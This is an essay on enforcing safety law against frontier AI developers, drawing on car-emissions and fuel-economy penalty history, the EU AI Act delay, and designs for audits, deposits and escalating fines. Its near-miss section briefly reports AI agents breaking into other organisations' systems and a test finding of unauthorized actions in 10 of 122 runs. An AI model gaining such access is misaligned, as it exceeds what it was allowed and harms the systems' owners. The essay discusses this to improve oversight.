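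A real agreement to pause would carry more legal risk. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering their reasons. Even if a court considered them, it might not accept safety as one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead adds that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would help plaintiffs prove that an agreement existed.

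Courts have good reason to be suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research program on pollution controls to delay installing them. AI developers could similarly use a common safety standard to agree on the least demanding tests or to keep out a smaller rival.

AI developers have asked for an antitrust exemption. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had some support in Congress. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what cooperation the law already allows.

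An order from a public authority avoids most of this problem. If a law requires every developer to publish a report by June 1, those that comply are following the law rather than an agreement among themselves. Felstead makes the same point about a pause required by statute. The authority also has to answer to courts and the public for the order's terms. The engine decrees, for instance, were open to public comment for 30 days, and a judge had to approve them.

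A voluntary deal with a government offers less protection. In 2019 four carmakers agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government planned to require, and the Justice Department investigated whether they had broken antitrust law. It closed the case without charges the next year, after months of investigation. A developer that joined a common safety plan under the voluntary US framework could face a similar investigation.

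An enforcer can reduce this risk by negotiating with each developer separately and issuing separate orders, as the American government did with the engine makers. It can publish the common terms itself, so that no developer has to ask a rival what it accepted. It should also keep each company's release dates and prices from the others. If the developers need to meet about a technical question, such as how to test for biological weapons risk, officials should attend and keep a record.

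## Writing rules that can still be enforced when everyone breaks them

After the EPA and a federal judge refused to postpone the 2002 deadline for truck engines, the manufacturers had to meet it or pay. But companies that can't persuade a regulator or a judge can still ask lawmakers to change the law. Carmakers did so successfully in the US and Europe in 2025, and a year later the EU postponed part of its AI Act six days before that part was due to apply. Anyone drafting a safety rule for frontier developers therefore has to predict what lawmakers will do when a whole industry is about to be penalized.

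### Penalties that lawmakers removed or postponed

#### Carbon dioxide from European cars

EU law limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars. From 2025, the EU-wide target was 15% below the 2021 level. A carmaker that exceeds its limit owes €95 per new car registered for every gram per kilometer over the limit. The Commission must charge the full amount.

On April 1, 2025, the European Commission proposed to judge each carmaker on its average across 2025, 2026 and 2027. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains that the industry had asked for more flexibility and supports around 13 million jobs and over 7% of the EU's GDP. The Commission called the change "one-off" and kept the targets. Member states gave final approval on May 27, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council gives final approval to additional flexibility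 for carmakers* (2025).

There was a reasonable case for the change. Carmakers can't make people buy electric cars, and sales had grown more slowly than expected, as ESG Today's *EU Lawmakers Adopt Rules Giving Automakers More Time to Meet Emissions Targets* notes. A Volkswagen spokesman told Argus that every euro spent on penalties "would be a poorly invested euro". Volkswagen still has to make up its shortfall. In 2025 it was 8 grams over its limit, according to New Mobility News' *ICCT* (2026), which reports calculations by the research group whose road tests exposed the company's diesels. If Volkswagen sells the same number of cars each year, it must now stay below its limits for 2026 and 2027 by a total of 8 grams.

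Under the old rule, that excess would have cost Volkswagen €760 per car, or about €2.2 billion in total. EVMagz gives a range of €1.7 billion to €2.2 billion.

Lawmakers had heard carmakers warn in 2024 that the industry faced €15 billion in fines for 2025. Transport & Environment's *EV progress report* later put the total at no more than €2 billion. The group campaigned against the relief, and its maximum for the whole industry is slightly below the ICCT's figure for Volkswagen alone, but both figures are far below €15 billion. The carmakers had assumed that cars sold in 2025 would be no cleaner than those sold in early 2024, but three groups of carmakers with half the market met the target in the first year. The Commission had not tested their forecast because it thought a temporary change needed no evaluation.

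The change was followed by others. In September 2025 the Commission brought forward its review of the later targets to December, according to Transport & Environment (2026). It then proposed a three-year average for the 2030 target as well, and the industry asked for five years. Truck makers also got a temporary concession, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Heavy-duty vehicles* attributes to the slow installation of chargers along motorways. A carmaker deciding how much to invest in meeting its next target now has good reason to expect more relief.

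#### American fuel economy

Congress went further and set the maximum fine for missing federal fuel-economy standards at $0.00, in a tax and spending law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. The standards stayed in force, as Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties* points out, so carmakers must still meet them but pay no fine if they don't.

The regulator then told carmakers they would owe nothing for any model year since 2022, according to Reuters' *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties* (2025). It had not yet calculated the fines for those years, so the total saving is unknown, but earlier fines suggest it could be large. Schwab's *Trump regulators to zero out fuel economy fines dating to 2022* (2025) reports that Fiat Chrysler owed close to $583 million for model years 2016 to 2020 and General Motors about $128 million for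 2016 and 2017, while Ford had never paid a fine.

Critics of the standards said they amounted to an electric-car mandate. The target for model year 2026 was about 49 miles per gallon, or about 37 on the road by one Consumer Reports analyst's rule of thumb. The latest federal estimate of the actual average was about 27. The fines had also failed to deter some carmakers, which preferred to pay because less efficient vehicles were so profitable, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. These are good arguments for an easier standard or a higher fine, but weak ones for keeping the standard and abolishing the fine.

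Abolishing past fines also hurt companies that had complied with the rule. A carmaker could meet the standard by buying credits from a cleaner rival such as Tesla, and one that had already bought them for 2022 was now worse off than one that had waited. Congress abolished the fines even though Tesla, which earned $2.8 billion from credits under various programs in 2024, had a strong financial reason to defend them.

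The regulator's slowness made this easier. Fiat Chrysler's successor, Stellantis, did not pay its fines for 2019 and 2020 until 2024. If the regulator had collected the 2022 fines by early 2025, Congress would have had to refund the money, which is harder to defend than canceling fines the regulator had not yet issued.

#### High-risk AI in Europe

The AI Act sets separate duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Most of these duties were to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into products such as toys and medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

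The reasons, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), were that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would have checked them. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that only eight member states had told the Commission which authority to contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

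This was the best justified of the three changes, because companies could hardly be confident they were complying before the standards existed. The economic case is less certain. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) says the wider digital package could save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates one-sided and warns that some amendments could create loopholes.

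The delay rewarded companies that had gambled on it. If companies learn that a late standard postpones a duty, those that help write the next standard will have a reason to work slowly. Lawmakers could avoid this by specifying what happens if a standard is late, for example that companies use their own documented method until it arrives.

The duties for general-purpose models were not postponed. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Commission gained its powers over these models on August 2, 2026, as planned. Having the Code of Practice ready and signed by most of the leading developers probably helped.

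| | EU car emissions | US fuel economy | EU high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When lawmakers acted | In the first year of the stricter limit | Three model years after the earliest canceled fines | Just before most of the duties applied |
| What companies still owe | The same average, measured over three years | The standard, with no fine for missing it | Most of the same duties, 12 to 16 months later |
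| Who lost by complying early | Carmakers that met the limit in 2025 | Carmakers that bought credits | Companies that prepared for 2026 |

Both car laws set the fine by a formula, so carmakers had little to gain from asking the regulator for leniency and turned to lawmakers instead. A formula can't guarantee that companies will pay, but with one in place, anyone who wants to spare them has to do so openly, by a vote.

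### Too rigid or too flexible

Political opposition may defeat a strict rule. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement for frontier developers, then dropped it after months of negotiations. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the industry heavily influenced those negotiations. A flexible rule is easier to keep in law, but a company may be able to satisfy it without doing anything. Each of the following drafting choices can fail in either way.

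| Drafting choice | Too rigid if | Too flexible if |
|---|---|---|
| Small duties that start early | A filing error makes a model illegal to sell | Nobody can check what the company files |
| Powers that begin with the duty | Companies face the maximum fine before any guidance exists | The agency promises not to use them for a year |
| Reports of near misses | Every harmless test failure needs its own report | The developer decides what counts |
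| Automatic daily penalties | They reach ruinous sums during an honest legal dispute | The agency can waive them in private |
| Independent audit | Too few auditors are qualified to do the work in time | The developer picks a lenient auditor |
| Deposits or insurance | Small developers can't afford them | The insurer excludes the worst risks |
| A published order of enforcement | The agency must pursue a trivial case because it ranks first | The order lists only broad topics |
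| Plans for a suspension | A developer can't add a customer without approval | Every customer counts as essential |

### Small duties and early powers

The first companies to break a new rule are easier to stop than a whole industry. Illinois may have found a way to identify them early. METR notes that from January 1, 2027, a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The duties to write a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later. To prove a filing violation, the state only has to show that one document is missing, so it can finish a case before the harder duties begin.

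The state agency can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without a current statement, which a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue earns in less than a second. The fine is useful mainly because it creates a public record of which companies ignore the law. The ban on operating without a statement is a much stronger threat, but only if Illinois is willing to use it, and the state might look ridiculous if it blocked a popular model over a missing form.

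Enforcement powers should start on the same day as the duty they enforce. The EU's year without them allowed a shared violation to develop, although the argument for a gentle start was reasonable. The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and says they will continue now that it can impose fines. It could have held the same discussions with its powers already in force.

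A lawmaker who wants a gentler start could instead cap first-year fines at a tenth of the maximum. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the cap would be €60 million instead of €600 million. To stop companies from taking advantage of the lower cap, the full maximum should apply to any breach that continues into the second year.

### Near misses

SB 53's reporting rule set such a high threshold for harm that it didn't cover the break-ins by AI agents. A better rule would require a report whenever a model gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems, even if it did no harm there. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

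But a very low threshold would overwhelm the agency. Britain's AI Security Institute found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs. At that rate, a developer that ran 100,000 similar tests a year would have to report about 8,000 of them. The law could require a report within 72 hours if an agent got into someone else's system, and a monthly count of less serious cases.

To keep developers reporting near misses, the law could waive the fine for any near miss reported on time, unless the developer had been reckless. It could also impose a heavy fine for hiding one. An agency could then compare developers' monthly counts and ask any developer that reported none to explain why.

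### Penalties that start automatically

If a daily penalty starts automatically, an official who wants to be lenient has to step in to stop it. Such a penalty works best when the breach is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a report was filed. It is a poor fit for disputed questions, such as whether a report is detailed enough.

The penalty for missing a deadline could start small and rise quickly. For example, a developer could owe $100,000 a day for the first 30 days, $1 million a day for the next 30, and $10 million a day after that.

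| Days late | Total owed ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 3 |
| 60 | 33 |
| 90 | 333 |

If fines start small and rise over time, and four of five developers comply in the first two months, only one is left to ask for relief when the large penalties begin. A fine that started at $10 million a day would give all five a reason to lobby together from the first day. They might still lobby together against rising fines, since they would know the schedule in advance, but each could also avoid the fines cheaply by publishing its report.

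Roll Call describes a federal proposal with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Fines of that size would be enough to get most missing documents published, but they would not stop the developer in the earlier example, which gained about $13 million a day by releasing a model early.

An extension should also follow a rule written in advance. For example, the law could allow one 60-day extension for the whole industry if the official guidance is late. Companies would then have less reason to hope that a shared failure would get them an extension.

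### Who should choose the auditor

Under Illinois' law, the auditor must understand frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay may not depend on what it finds. The developer must provide the material the auditor reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read it on the premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied and explains any material deviations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report online.

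But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that reports problems may not be hired again. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to several American proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest when it approved Enron's accounts.

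An agency could license several auditors, assign one to each developer at random, and split the cost among the developers in proportion to revenue. If five audits cost $50 million in total, a developer with 40% of the combined revenue would pay $20 million whichever auditor it got. Because developers wouldn't choose their auditors, the auditors would have less reason to please them. This requires several qualified auditors, but the people who understand frontier models best often work for frontier developers or hope to.

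Companies also worry about their secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, who warned that "aggressive" auditing could put trade secrets at risk. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, said that skipping such audits would be riskier. Having auditors read documents on the developer's premises would address much of Hedger's concern.

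Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed that the industry set up its own regulator, modeled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) reply in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by the SEC. An industry body would be especially weak when every developer had broken the same rule, because the companies running it would all be guilty.

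### Insurance and deposits

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance to auditors hired by developers. An insurer that misjudges a developer's safety loses its own money when something goes wrong, while a lenient auditor may win more business. Insurers could also charge careful developers less, which would reward safety without state action.

Insurers, however, have little reason to check for violations that may never lead to a claim, such as a missing training-data summary. They may also be unable to pay for the worst disasters. If five developers skip the same test and all their models have the same flaw, an insurer covering all five could face claims against them all at once. A law could require a fixed amount of cover, but it would still have to specify who pays for damage above that amount.

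A deposit is better suited to duties that prevent harm. Suppose a developer has to deposit $100 million before releasing a model and gets it back when an auditor confirms that it ran the required tests. At 5% interest, a three-month deposit costs the developer about $1.25 million. If the developer skips the tests, it loses the deposit even if the agency does nothing. The agency also doesn't have to worry that the developer will run out of money before it pays.

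The deposit alone wouldn't deter a breach worth $400 million, so the agency would still need the power to fine developers. The law should also scale the deposit to revenue, because $100 million could bankrupt a small developer.

### Enforcement priorities and plans for a suspension

Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that the AI Office was expected to begin with priority issues widespread among all developers, such as safety and security. This is a sensible place to look for shared violations, but because these priorities don't specify a company, no developer can tell whether it will be first.

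A law could require the agency to publish its criteria for choosing targets every January. The law should not set the criteria itself, because the most serious breach in 2027 may be trivial by 2030. The agency also needs enough staff to pursue targets in the order its criteria give. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people when enforcement began.

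Plans for a suspension have to exist before anyone needs them. The Commerce Department had to improvise its exemptions in June 2026, and Ramzanali and Lenhart say that informal negotiations ended the restrictions. A law could instead define the essential customers in advance and require them to practice switching to a substitute for one hour each year. The drills would take up hospitals' and power companies' time, but they would reveal which plans don't work in practice.

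### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

SB 53 binds a developer to its own promises but lets the developer change them. As written, the law would apparently let a developer shorten a six-week test to two weeks, release the model the next day, and publish the new promise with a justification almost a month later. The attorney general would then have to argue that the justification was inadequate, instead of proving that the developer had skipped four weeks of testing.

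Developers need to be able to change their frameworks. A test designed for last year's models may be useless for this year's, and a better one may take less time. A company that can't correct a mistaken promise may make only vague promises. Anthropic's separate, thinner framework for SB 53 suggests that developers already choose their binding promises carefully.

The law could let a developer strengthen its framework at any time. A weaker version would take effect only 60 days after publication and would never apply to a model already in testing. In the example, the developer would still have to run the six-week test on its current model. It could use the two-week test on the next one, after the agency and outside researchers had two months to object.

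Someone would have to judge whether a change weakens a framework. Replacing a six-week test with a different two-week test might improve safety, so an auditor could compare the two before the change took effect. If the auditor and the developer disagreed, the old promise would apply until the agency decided.

Developers would still have a reason to promise little at the start, so the law needs to set a minimum. It could require every framework to name the tests the developer will run, the results that would stop a release, and the executive who decides. New York's law already requires more detailed frameworks than California's does. A common minimum would also address Anthropic's complaint that it can't bind itself alone while competitors race ahead, at least for competitors covered by the same law.

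Lawmakers should be careful about writing specific tests into a statute. AI changes so quickly that a compulsory test could be obsolete before the law took effect, and companies would then have a good argument for repealing it. An agency could instead update a list of tests every six months, with a deadline that stayed the same even if one developer was late.

### Signs that a threat is credible

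People outside the government can track whether enforcement is working. As of early December 2026, little evidence is available for AI, so the table also uses the fuel-economy fines.

| Indicator | What to count | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Days from the start of a duty or breach to the first formal step | 387 days from the start of the EU's duties for general-purpose models to the first requests, including 22 after the powers began |
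| Time to payment | Years from the breach until the company pays | Stellantis paid in 2024 for model years 2019 and 2020 |
| Cases closed with a sanction | Share of all closed cases | None to count under the AI Act's duties for these models |
| Repeat breaches | Companies that break the same rule again after a penalty | Fiat Chrysler owed fuel-economy fines for five model years in a row |
| Missing documents | Share of required documents that nobody has published | 34% of EU training-data summaries in August 2026 and 37% in December |
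| Relief after a breach | Fines that lawmakers cancel before a company pays | US fuel-economy fines back to model year 2022 |

The date of the first EU requests comes from Mätzler. The Commission sent them soon after it gained its powers, but sending a letter is much easier than collecting a fine. An agency that wanted to look quick could send a letter to every developer on the first day and then do nothing.

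The share of cases closed with a sanction can mislead too, because an agency can raise it by bringing only easy cases. The share can also be high when sanctions fail to change behavior. The regulator fined Fiat Chrysler year after year, which would look excellent on this measure, but the company kept missing the standard. The fines averaged about $117 million a year, which the company evidently found cheaper than building different cars. Some of those fines arrived years late, so breaches in consecutive years don't prove that the company had ignored a penalty it had already paid.

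A low number of penalties isn't always a bad sign either. In the example with five developers and two cases a year, the agency never imposed a fine when everyone complied. Outsiders can tell success from inaction by checking whether the required documents exist and whether audits confirm that the tests took place. If an agency has imposed no fines and a third of the documents are missing, companies probably don't believe its threats.

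There are so few frontier developers that a single case can sharply change a percentage. A public list of every known breach would be more informative. It should give the dates of the agency's first action, its decision and any payment, and record whether the company broke the same rule again and whether lawmakers changed the rule before the case ended.
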